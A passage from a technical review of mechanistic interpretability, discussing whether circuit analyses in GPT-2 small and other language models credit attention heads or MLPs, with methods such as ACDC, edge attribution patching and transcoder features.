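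The study also doesn't show what a model with MLPs would do. Heimersheim and Janiak later found that a three-layer model with MLPs could do the task, while the three-layer attention-only model they first compared could not. They and Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, suspected that a larger or longer-trained three-layer attention-only model could also do it. Either way, the circuit is one solution, and a model with MLPs may have learned another.

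### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues studied what a single attention head, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, does across ordinary text, rather than which components perform a particular task. In their example, earlier layers tend to complete the phrase "All's fair in love and" by repeating "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, so the model can predict "war" instead.

To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, they deleted everything else it does. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the score of the word it attends to. They also kept only the 5% of earlier words that the model was most strongly predicting at that point, and replaced the head's output from all other words with an average. They scored the result as follows:

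$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Both terms measure the average change in the model's predictions, as KL divergence. $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the change when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the change when the head's whole direct effect on the scores is replaced by its average. If the two were 0.02 and 0.10, copy suppression would explain 80% of the effect. The actual result was 76.9%.

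The MLPs ran normally throughout. Two of them, in layers 10 and 11, come after the head, but McDougall and colleagues found that most of the head's effect on prediction error comes from acting directly on the scores, so these MLPs can't account for much of it. The MLPs before the head matter more, because the team used the output of MLP0 in place of the token embedding, and the prediction that the head suppresses comes from earlier layers, which include MLPs. They said they could not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

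Leaving out the MLPs is much less of a problem for McDougall and colleagues' analysis than for the name circuit. They claimed to describe the role of one head within a working model, not to show that a set of heads could do a task alone, so running the MLPs doesn't undermine their 76.9% figure.

### Learning labels from examples

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) describe a much larger circuit and test more fully what MLPs contribute to it. Their prompts list up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The model must then label a new sentence. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have three to four billion parameters each.

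The mechanism Qwen3-4B uses to classify a new sentence from labeled examples has been described as a lookup. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers record the class of each sentence at the position of its label. In later layers, about ninety "reader" heads attend from the final arrow to the labels whose recorded class matches that of the new sentence, and they copy those labels. Another 24 heads, the "brakes", lower the score of the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favor.

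Gao and Gao measured performance by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means the model considers the right label about seven times as likely as the wrong one. Knocking out twenty reader heads in Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while knocking out twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. The role of the MLPs appears to differ between their experiments.

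On prompts with twelve examples, the margin in Qwen3-4B was 0.68. Heads in the last six layers added 0.66 to it directly, heads in the nine layers below added 0.14, and the late MLPs subtracted 0.11. Judged by these direct contributions alone, the MLPs seem to matter little and slightly hinder the answer.

Gao and Gao then replaced the sentence in one example with a sentence of the other class, kept its label, and patched the output of twenty readers from the altered run into the original one. With invented words as labels, this moved the margin by 1.08. The effect fell to 0.81 when they held the inputs to the late heads at their original values, and to 0.39 when they also held the inputs to the late MLPs. The late MLPs therefore passed on about 0.42, or 39% of the total effect. They passed on about 27% in SmolLM3-3B, but the same test showed no such relay in Llama-3.2-3B. These prompts had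 six examples each, so the late MLPs may add to the readers' effect in this setting and counteract it in the one with twelve.

To test whether the named heads were enough, Gao and Gao replaced the output of the other heads, but only at the final position. They kept the late MLPs as part of the circuit and let everything at earlier positions run normally, including the steps that record each sentence's class at its label. As they pointed out, the test therefore covers only how the model reads the recorded labels at the end. Keeping 79 of the model's 1,152 heads preserved about 60% of the margin. Keeping 189 gave a larger margin than the full model, because many of the replaced heads had been reducing the margin.

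The heads depend on the MLPs outside the late layers. In a further experiment, removing these MLPs reduced the model's margin by 3.8 nats when the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", and by 1.1 nats when they were arbitrary symbols. Gao and Gao took this as evidence that the model's knowledge of what the label words mean lies outside the circuit. But the loss is still large with arbitrary symbols, which have no useful meaning for the MLPs to supply. If both figures are for Qwen3-4B, whose full margins on these prompts were 5.40 and 1.62, the model lost about 70% of its margin in both cases.

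The MLPs may be needed to recognize what kind of sentence the model is reading. Gao and Gao treated the layers that work out the class of the new sentence as an input to the circuit, not as part of it. Their results show that the lookup fails without that input. When the classes depended on something the model doesn't represent in a simple form, such as whether a word has an even number of letters, more examples didn't help. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71% when they wrote the class into the residual stream by hand.

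They also built a three-layer transformer without MLPs and set its weights by hand. It reproduced the lookup, so heads are enough to find and copy a label. But its inputs already contained the class of every sentence, and the model did not have to work out whether a sentence was a complaint or a compliment.

### When training decides whether MLPs are needed

The role of the MLPs can change even when the task and architecture stay the same. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers, with one MLP per layer, to predict how a sequence would continue when each item was one of ten states. The sequences came from random Markov chains, which are rules that give the probability of the next state from the current one.

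When trained on sequences from many different chains, the model learned to look for earlier occurrences of the present state and predict whatever had followed them, which is what an induction head does. When trained on sequences from fewer chains, it memorized the chains, using each sequence to recognize which chain had produced it and then recalling that chain's probabilities. The boundary was about 94 chains. Somewhat above that number, the model first formed an induction head and later switched to memorizing if training continued.

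To trace both solutions, Gibson and colleagues treated each attention block and each MLP as a node, with separate query, key and value inputs for attention. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. In the induction circuit, the second attention layer's query, key and value inputs all came mainly through the first MLP. But this MLP isn't necessary for an induction head, since one also formed in a model the team trained without it.

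An analyst who treated MLPs as part of the connections between heads would draw the usual diagram of one head feeding another. That diagram would describe the computation correctly and miss only the route the signal takes. Leaving out the MLPs would be a serious error in the memorizing circuit, where they compute something a weighted sum can't.

In that circuit, the first attention layer and the first MLP together turn each pair of neighboring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the second MLP combines the average with the present state to predict the next one:

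$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the vector for a pair of states, $\varphi_n$ is the average, and $\psi$ is the final step. The first MLP matters because if $\lambda$ were just the sum of a vector for the first state and a vector for the second, the average would depend only on how often each state appears in each position.

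The sequence ABABA contains the pairs AB, BA, AB and BA, while AABBA contains AA, AB, BB and BA. In both, A comes first in two pairs and second in two pairs, so the averages would be identical. But A is always followed by B in the first sequence and only half the time in the second. To distinguish the sequences, the model needs a separate vector for each pair, which requires a nonlinear function such as an MLP. Gibson and colleagues patched the average from one sequence into another, and the model then predicted according to the chain the average came from, which confirmed that the average identifies the chain.

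### Task or analyst

The table compares these studies with the two from GPT-2 small.

| Task | Study | Candidate nodes | Decisive step | Treatment of MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right name | Wang and colleagues | Heads | Heads copy the name | All left running |
| Picking a later year | Hanna and colleagues | Heads and MLPs | Late MLPs raise later years | Nodes |
| Arithmetic | Stolfo and colleagues | Attention layers and MLPs | MLPs produce the result | Nodes |
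| Modular addition | Nanda and colleagues | The whole one-layer model | Attention and the MLP multiply cosines and sines | Part of the algorithm |
| Factual recall | Meng and colleagues; Geva and colleagues | Attention and MLPs | MLPs enrich the subject, heads extract the answer | Nodes |
| Five tasks in text and images | Nikankin and colleagues | Heads and single neurons | A mixed set, about 7% of components for text | Nodes, with other neurons replaced |
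| Naming the next argument | Heimersheim and Janiak | Heads | Heads copy the argument | None in the model |
| Suppressing a repeated word | McDougall and colleagues | One head | The head lowers the word's score | Left running; MLP0 used as embedding |
| Labelling from examples | Gao and Gao | Mainly heads | Heads look up and copy a label | Late MLPs kept; others outside the circuit |
| Continuing a sequence, many chains | Gibson and colleagues | Attention blocks and MLPs | Attention finds and copies what came next | Nodes, but the first MLP isn't necessary |
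| Continuing a sequence, few chains | Gibson and colleagues | Attention blocks and MLPs | MLPs encode the chain and recall its probabilities | Nodes |

Whether heads or MLPs carry out the decisive step depends largely on the task. In the arithmetic, year and factual-recall studies, the model had to produce something that wasn't in the prompt, and researchers who included MLPs in their analysis found them essential. Where the answer was already in the prompt, heads found and copied it. Gibson and colleagues provide the best evidence that this isn't just a result of looking only at heads. They included both heads and MLPs and still found that attention does the essential work in the induction circuit.

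The head-only accounts leave out the MLPs' supporting work because of the analysts' choices. In the pretrained models that have MLPs, no set of heads in the table has been enough without the MLPs. GPT-2 small fails the name task if it keeps all its heads but only its first MLP, and Gao and Gao's models lose a large part of their margin without the earlier MLPs. The two models that copy without MLPs are the docstring model, which never had any, and Adhikari's, which learned only one task.

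However, researchers tended to search only among heads when they expected heads to perform the task, so few studies of large models test copying tasks with every component as a candidate. The conclusion that heads perform copying is therefore less certain for large pretrained models than for the two-layer ones.

### Why the chosen tasks suited heads

Nikankin and colleagues kept only prompts with one-word answers and fitted the prompts for each task to a template, so a given position always held the same kind of token. They describe both constraints as standard in circuit discovery. A one-word answer lets a researcher measure success from the scores at a single position, and a template lets them average or swap a component's output at the same position in every prompt.

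Circuit analyses can still find MLPs in tasks that meet both constraints, such as the year task and the sums and factual questions in Nikankin and colleagues' study. Combining such prompts with an answer that the model only has to copy favors heads. If two prompts differ in one word, information about that word must reach the final position before it can change the answer. Only heads can carry it there, so a patching experiment is bound to find some heads. It will find MLPs only if they are among the candidates and respond differently to the two words.

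Heads that copy are also easy to interpret, because the logit lens shows directly whether a head raises the logit of the word it attends to. The effect of an MLP that prepares the representation of a name is less obvious, because it appears only in what later heads do with that representation.

Some choices of task favored heads before the analysis began. Heimersheim and Janiak looked for behaviors that a four-layer attention-only model handled much better than a three-layer one, so every candidate was a behavior that heads could perform alone. They also studied only how the model chooses among the argument names, not how it knows that an argument name should come next. McDougall and colleagues avoided this selection by sampling ordinary web text. Their description of copy suppression fitted 80% of cases from the 5% of predictions that head 10.7 affected most.

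Arbitrary words have a similar effect. Random first names, invented labels and randomly chosen argument names let researchers separate what the model reads in the prompt from what it already knows. This makes the experiments cleaner, but studies of factual recall suggest that MLPs supply much of what a model knows about a word. In Gao and Gao's prompts, the model lost more than three times as many nats without its earlier MLPs when meaningful labels replaced symbols.

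## What automated search finds when MLPs count as components

Automated search can test every head and every MLP in a large model on copying tasks, which few of the studies above did. A program scores all the components by the same rule, so an analyst doesn't have to choose in advance which ones to examine. The analyst still chooses the scoring rule and what counts as one component, and both choices affect how many MLPs the search returns.

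### Cutting edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide circuit research into three steps. Researchers first choose a behavior, with prompts and a metric, and then a graph, which determines whether the nodes are heads, MLPs or neurons. Finally, they patch the graph until only the important connections are left. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step, so researchers still choose the graph. For GPT-2 small, Conmy and colleagues used a graph with all 144 heads and all 12 MLPs. They compared ACDC with an older pruning method that had ranked only heads and kept every MLP, so they extended that method to score MLPs too.

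ACDC needs a set of prompts and a corrupted version of each. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every component's output.
2. Start at the output node of the full graph.
3. Take one edge into this node, replace the value it carries with the stored one, and run the original prompts.
4. Delete the edge for good if this barely changes the model's predictions. Otherwise restore it.
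5. After testing every edge into the node, move to the node before it, and continue back to the embedding.

The test in step 4 compares the full graph $G$ with the current subgraph $H$:

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far the subgraph's predictions are from the full model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. If $\tau = 0.0575$ and cutting an edge raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.11, the search removes the edge because the increase of 0.01 is below $\tau$. If cutting the next edge raises the divergence from 0.11 to 0.20, the search keeps that edge because the increase of 0.09 is above $\tau$.

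ACDC treats MLPs much more strictly than the 87% test of the name circuit did, because an MLP can no longer help a head through an edge that ACDC has deleted. KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, so it can register the effect of a component that makes the model expect a name. But Conmy and colleagues' corrupted prompts for the name task were the same sentences with three different names. As in the year task, such a component therefore writes nearly the same thing in both runs, and the search can cut its edges with little effect on the KL divergence.

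On the year task, one run kept 68 of the graph's roughly 32,900 edges. All 68 belong to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and they include a path from MLP0 through heads in the middle layers to the late MLPs. On the name task, a run on prompts from a single template recovered nine heads, all from Wang and colleagues' list of 26. A run with a much lower threshold kept 443 edges and added the Negative Name Movers, along with heads outside the list, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

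The result depends on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. If two components do the same job, the search can delete the first one it tests and then keep the second because it has become necessary. Chen and colleagues reran ACDC on the name task with the same threshold, changing only the order of the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run, and 608 appeared in at least one.

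### Scoring every component at once

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests, and its larger searches took several hours even on GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a component $c$ with output $a_c$, a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$, the score is:

$$s_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

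The first factor is how much the component's output changes between the two prompts. The second is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the metric $L$ is to a small change in that output. A component whose output is the same on both prompts scores zero.

EAP's estimate fails where the metric is locally flat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the metric is 3 times a component's output, capped at 3. The output is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching lowers the metric from 3 to 0. But the metric is already capped at an output of 2, so its gradient there is zero and EAP gives the component a score of 0.

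In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov address this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input. If $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, then:

$$s_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

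The usual choice is $m = 5$. If the component's output in the example changes linearly with the embeddings, the five points are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The gradient is 3 at the first three and 0 at the other two, so the average is 1.8. The score is (0 − 2) × 1.8 = −3.6, close to the true change of −3. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the metric, because a gradient taken only on the clean prompt, where the model's divergence from itself is at its minimum, is zero for every component.

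The same formula applies to edges. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) ranks edges by the absolute value of the result, so an edge that works against the right answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

A third method, relevance patching (RelP), multiplies the same change in output by a different gradient. It computes this gradient on a modified copy of the model that treats attention patterns, the scale of layer normalisation, and the ratio of each neuron's output to its input as constants. Fixing this ratio makes each neuron linear. Because attention patterns are held constant, RelP does not measure a component's effect on where later heads attend. In the name circuit, it would therefore miss most of what the S-Inhibition Heads do, since they work by making the Name Movers attend less to "John".

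All these methods can select MLPs on the same terms as attention heads. They still favor certain tasks, because every version of EAP needs a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). They are also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the indirect-object prompts, EAP returned different circuits, which matched less closely when they included more edges.

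### Circuits that consist mostly of MLPs

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applies EAP-IG and RelP to five models with roughly 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. It uses six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object in a passage, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions.

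For each task they took 1,000 prompts. On each prompt they scored every head and every MLP and kept the top 10%. The circuit for the task consists of the components they kept on at least half of the prompts. They then measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

MLPs are about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B, but Li and Subramani report that they make up as much as 41% of a circuit. Their breakdown by task goes a little higher, to 49% for addition. In the two Gemma models, MLPs account for an average of 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. This table gives the share of MLPs in the circuits for a copying task and a computing task:

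| Model | MLPs among all components | Indirect objects, EAP-IG | Addition, EAP-IG | Indirect objects, RelP | Addition, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11% | 95% | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 11% | 95% | 100% | 27% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 35% | 49% | 40% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 4% | 35% | 47% | 37% | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 29% | 35% | 26% | 34% |

The Gemma figures look extreme partly because of the cut-off. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, so the top 10% is 24 components. On indirect-object prompts, the 24 that EAP-IG ranks highest are on average 22.2 MLPs and 1.8 heads. With the top 30%, the circuit has 25.6 MLPs and 45.4 heads, and the MLPs' share falls to about 36%. The share falls because EAP-IG ranks almost every MLP in this model above almost every head, so nearly all the components added to the larger circuit are heads.

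The table also gives some evidence that copying relies more on heads than computing does. In all five models and with both methods, MLPs make up a larger share of the circuit for addition than of the one for indirect objects. The difference is largest in the smallest RelP circuits, which Li and Subramani built from the top 1% of components. At that size, the indirect-object circuits contain only heads in all five models, while the addition circuits contain only MLPs in four models and 82% MLPs in Qwen3-4B. This is better evidence that heads do the copying than the head-only studies provide, because here the search could have selected MLPs. But this evidence comes from one scoring method and from circuits of about a dozen components at most, and EAP-IG includes MLPs even in the smallest indirect-object circuits.

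The science questions show how much the choice of corrupted prompt matters. Answering them takes knowledge, which studies of factual recall trace largely to MLPs, yet the smallest RelP circuits for them consist entirely of heads in the two Gemma models and are 75% heads in the two Llama models. Li and Subramani made the corrupted prompts by reordering the answer choices. The model needs the same scientific fact for both versions, so a component that supplies the fact may produce similar output for both and score low. The versions differ in the position of the correct choice, which heads have to find.

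The two methods agree poorly. Li and Subramani compared circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number found in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task in the same model average 0.23, the score of two 24-component circuits that share nine components. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap much more, at 0.56. For indirect objects in Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit is 95% MLPs and the RelP circuit is 81% heads. Both methods only approximate the effect of patching, so neither can be used to check the other.

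### Why a whole MLP and a single head are unequal units

Researchers split each attention layer into its heads but usually keep each MLP whole. In GPT-2 small, this gives twelve small candidate components and one large one per layer. A head has about 200,000 weights and an MLP has about 4.7 million, 24 times as many.

MLPs have an advantage in any ranking by score when each MLP is one node and each attention head is a separate node. An MLP's output is the sum of what its 3,072 neurons write, so its score is the sum of their scores, while an attention layer's score is divided among its heads. Suppose an attention layer has a total effect of 2.4, spread evenly over 12 heads, and the MLP has an effect of 1.2. Each head scores 0.2, so the MLP ranks above all twelve, although the attention layer has twice the effect. A search that treated attention layers as whole nodes would rank the attention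 layer above the MLP.

A component's size also affects how much an analyst learns from finding it in a circuit. If the search returns head 9.9, the analyst can look at where it attends and which tokens' scores it raises, and has some chance of describing its job. If the search returns an MLP, the analyst learns only that something among thousands of neurons matters. Splitting MLPs into neurons avoids this problem but produces far more components. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs, but between about 229,000 and 350,000 neurons.

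### The same MLPs for every task

The main objection to reading these results as a discovery about MLPs comes from Li and Subramani themselves. A circuit should be specific to its task, so removing it should harm that task more than removing another task's circuit does. To test this, they measured how far accuracy on each task fell when they set the outputs of its own circuit to zero, then subtracted the average fall when they removed the circuits of the other five tasks.

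| Circuits | Gap, EAP-IG | Gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Removing the addition circuit found by EAP-IG hurts performance on the indirect-object task about as much as removing the indirect-object circuit found by the same method. The gap stayed small, at 1.6 points, when Li and Subramani replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros.

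The circuits are interchangeable because they contain mostly the same MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLPs, half the MLPs in the model. The other three are attention heads. One attends mostly to the start-of-text token, and the other two attend to relevant words in every task. Li and Subramani did not analyze the 14 MLPs.

To check that each circuit matters more than an arbitrary set of components, they removed a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs from the rest of the model. This usually did less damage than removing the circuit. In the Gemma models, however, no exact match is possible for the EAP-IG circuits, because a circuit that contains 22 of the 26 MLPs leaves only four to draw from.

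One explanation for the overlap is that MLPs do general work that every task depends on, such as turning tokens into useful representations. This fits the view of MLP0 in GPT-2 small as an extension of the embedding. If this explanation is right, Wang and colleagues' map left out processing that all tasks share, and adding "MLPs 0 to 11" would have explained little about indirect objects. The other explanation is superposition. One MLP can hold separate features for names and for sums, and a search over whole MLPs would return it for both tasks. In that case the MLPs may do something specific to indirect objects that a search over whole MLPs is too coarse to show.

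The neuron results support the second explanation for most tasks. Removing the neurons that recur across addition prompts damages addition far more than anything else, so MLPs contain parts that are specific to addition. But neurons recur much less than whole components. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit covers a median of 88.6% of the components in the circuit for a single prompt, but only 3.9% of the neurons. An analyst therefore has to choose between a stable list that fits every task and a specific one that changes from prompt to prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits built from sparse autoencoder features behaved much like the neuron circuits, though they were about a tenth of the size. Transcoder features are another unit finer than whole components.

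The indirect-object task is an exception. Removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, so the fixed group of neurons that the method found isn't necessary for picking the right name. Either the heads select the name and need only general support from the MLPs, or the important neurons differ between pairs of names. Li and Subramani's test with features in Gemma 2 2B favors the second explanation. Removing the 256 features that recur across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top 10% of features for each prompt separately lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They concluded that the recurring features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary. These features come from the residual stream, which heads and MLPs both write to, so the test doesn't show which of them produced the name-specific features.

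At the level of whole components, circuits for different tasks differ mostly in their heads, because the MLPs are in the part they share. This does not vindicate the head lists, because when Li and Subramani removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not another's, they generally hurt other tasks as much as the task in question. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the others lost 25%. Shared heads are not good evidence of a shared method either. Earlier work on GPT-2 medium found that the name task and a task about colored objects share 78% of their heads, and took this as a sign that the model solves both in a similar way. But Li and Subramani's circuits for addition and for science questions also overlap heavily, although those tasks have little in common.

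### The head list as an answer key

Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC against published circuits that people had worked out by hand. An edge counts as correct if it is in the published circuit. The score is the area under a curve that plots the share of correct edges found against the share of other edges wrongly returned, as the threshold varies. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. ACDC scored 0.869 on the name task and 0.853 on the year task when it optimized KL divergence, and 0.589 and 0.461 when it optimized each task's own metric.

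The name circuit was a list of heads, so it didn't specify which edges to and from MLPs were correct. Conmy and colleagues therefore added all connections between the MLPs and the 26 heads, the input and the output. Their answer key has 1,041 edges in total. The number added by this rule can be roughly estimated from the layers of the 26 heads. Each head reads from every MLP in an earlier layer through three inputs and writes to every MLP in its own layer or a later one, which makes 690 edges. The MLPs' links to the input and the output add 24. If the rule is taken literally, about 700 of the 1,041 "correct" edges involve an MLP, though Wang and colleagues had tested none of them individually.

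This comparison therefore doesn't penalize a method for returning MLPs, as long as it connects them to the listed heads. A method that returned every link between heads and no MLPs could find at most about a third of the correct edges. The key counts so many MLP edges as correct that it hardly tests what a method finds out about MLPs. A program that returned every edge touching an MLP, without looking at the task, would include about 69% of the correct edges and only about 8% of the incorrect ones.

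Hanna and colleagues' year circuit was a better reference for checking automated search because it already contained MLPs. It let all earlier layers feed the queries of the middle heads, but those connections would have made up more than half of the edges, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from the early MLPs. They warned that the hand-made circuits are likely to include extraneous edges and miss more important ones, which limits what their comparison can prove.

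Chen and colleagues found a circuit that matches the answer key but not the explanation behind it. Its three edges run from the input to MLP0, from MLP0 to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. With every other edge in GPT-2 small set to zero, the circuit scores the right name above the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts. All three edges are of kinds marked correct in the answer key, but head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which in the published account works against the right answer. With nothing reaching its queries and keys, the head must attend equally to every position, and it lowers the score of each word it reads. If "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, the score for "John" falls more, which is probably why the circuit favors "Mary".

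The list of heads has a stronger influence on tests of AI agents that do interpretability research. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that designs experiments to work out what each part of a circuit does. They "assume access to the ground truth components" and give the agent the parts from six published analyses, so it doesn't search for them. For the name task in GPT-2 small, the agent gets 18 heads and no MLPs. For the year task, it gets four MLPs and eight heads, one head more than in the circuit described above. The lists for the other four tasks, one of which is the name task in a different model, contain only heads.

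A second model, GPT-5, then matches each of the agent's explanations to one of the roles the original researchers described. The agent has no way to report that an MLP matters for indirect objects, and no published role would match such a report, so this design cannot test whether the MLPs do anything in the name task.

Haklay and colleagues looked for weaknesses in this kind of evaluation and found several. Published roles can be wrong or incomplete. In Pythia-160M, a head that earlier work had labeled a previous-token head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. Claude could also recite the name circuit from memory, including its classes of heads and most of their layer and head numbers, so an agent may have memorized the published list before it starts. Claude's accuracy didn't come from memory alone, though, because it fell sharply when Haklay and colleagues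 scrambled most of the experimental results.

A second proposed measure doesn't rely on the published roles of components. It swaps the weights of two heads and checks how much the model's predictions change, on the theory that heads with the same role are interchangeable. But the agent still works from the published list of components, and the measure is defined only for heads. The results cover five of the six tasks and leave out the year task, the only one with MLPs.

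## The two tasks re-examined feature by feature

Treating a whole MLP as one node explains little, and a single neuron may have several meanings. In 2024, researchers re-examined both GPT-2 small tasks using features, which they obtained by training a second network, a transcoder, to imitate each MLP. For the year task, this gave a shorter account of MLP 10 and explained part of what the 2023 study had left open. For the name task, it mostly confirmed the published heads, and the main new finding was in a part of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had chosen not to trace.

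### How a transcoder imitates an MLP

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. For an MLP with input $x$, the transcoder computes:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A feature's encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what the feature adds to the output, scaled by its activation. The $b$ terms are learned constants.

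Training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes any difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's. The second penalizes the total activation of the features, which pushes most activations to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a less accurate imitation. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) trains transcoders for all 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features each. Depending on the layer, between about 20 and 95 features are active on an average token.

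A sparse autoencoder also produces sparse features, but it only reconstructs the vector it receives. When trained on an MLP's output, it describes that output without showing how the MLP computed it, whereas a transcoder's features connect the MLP's input to its output.

The transcoder's formula looks almost the same as the MLP's, with two matrices and a nonlinear function between them. Ge and colleagues therefore ask why the nonlinearity is an obstacle in the MLP but acceptable in the transcoder. They answer that sparsity makes the transcoder's units interpretable, so an analyst can use each one as a node. The nonlinear function is then inside a node that has a meaning, as it was in the vision circuits of 2020.

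The "keep … at" neuron shows the difference. A transcoder feature for the same phrase would receive 1 from each word and subtract 1.5. With both words present, its input and activation are both 0.5. With only one word, its input is −0.5 and its activation is 0. Each word contributes 1 to the input whether or not the other is present. The feature still combines the two words nonlinearly, but an analyst can read the condition from the two weights and the constant.

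### Tracing one feature to the next

All features read from the residual stream and write to it, so the direct connection between two of them is a product of two vectors. If feature $i$ has activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer has encoder vector $e_j$, then $i$ contributes this much to the input of $j$ at the same token:

$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

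Only the activation $z_i$ depends on the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $d_i \cdot e_j$ is 0.5. Feature $i$ then adds 1.5 to the input of feature $j$ when its activation is 3, and 0.5 when its activation is 1. Because $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the model and its transcoders, it is again a kind of fixed table entry, like those the 2021 path expansion provided for models without MLPs.

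Patching through a real MLP can't give this number. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates some later feature on one prompt. Patching doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. An analyst can look up both connections in the weights.

Features at different tokens connect through heads. If a head at position $t$ gives the weight $A_{ts}$ to position $s$, feature $i$ at $s$ contributes:

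$$A_{ts}\; z_i(x)\,\big(e_j \cdot W_{OV}\, d_i\big)$$

The same idea works for the vocabulary. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix gives a score for each token. Dunefsky and colleagues call these scores the feature's de-embedding. For one feature of MLP0 in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

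To see how much these tools reveal by themselves, the team picked random features from the layer 8 transcoder and tried to work out what each one detects without reading the text on which it fires. For one feature, the largest contributions came from MLP0 features for semicolons at the current token, years at the token before it and an opening bracket a few tokens earlier. A layer 6 feature, whose own connections led back to surnames, also contributed. The team guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in citations, and the texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". A head-only circuit could have shown that information moved from the earlier tokens, but not that the MLPs combined it to detect a citation.

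Transcoder features also seem about as easy to interpret as those of sparse autoencoders. The team judged 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the others.

### MLP 10 in the year task

To study MLP 10, Dunefsky and colleagues ran the model on the 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and selected the transcoder features whose activations varied most across these prompts.

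They then traced what makes these features active. The strongest connections ran from MLP0 features, through head 9.1, to the features of MLP 10, and the de-embeddings of those MLP0 features were two-digit numbers. The same pattern appeared in the fixed part of the connection, which is computed from the weights alone. The team had not expected this, since only 100 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The match is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence.

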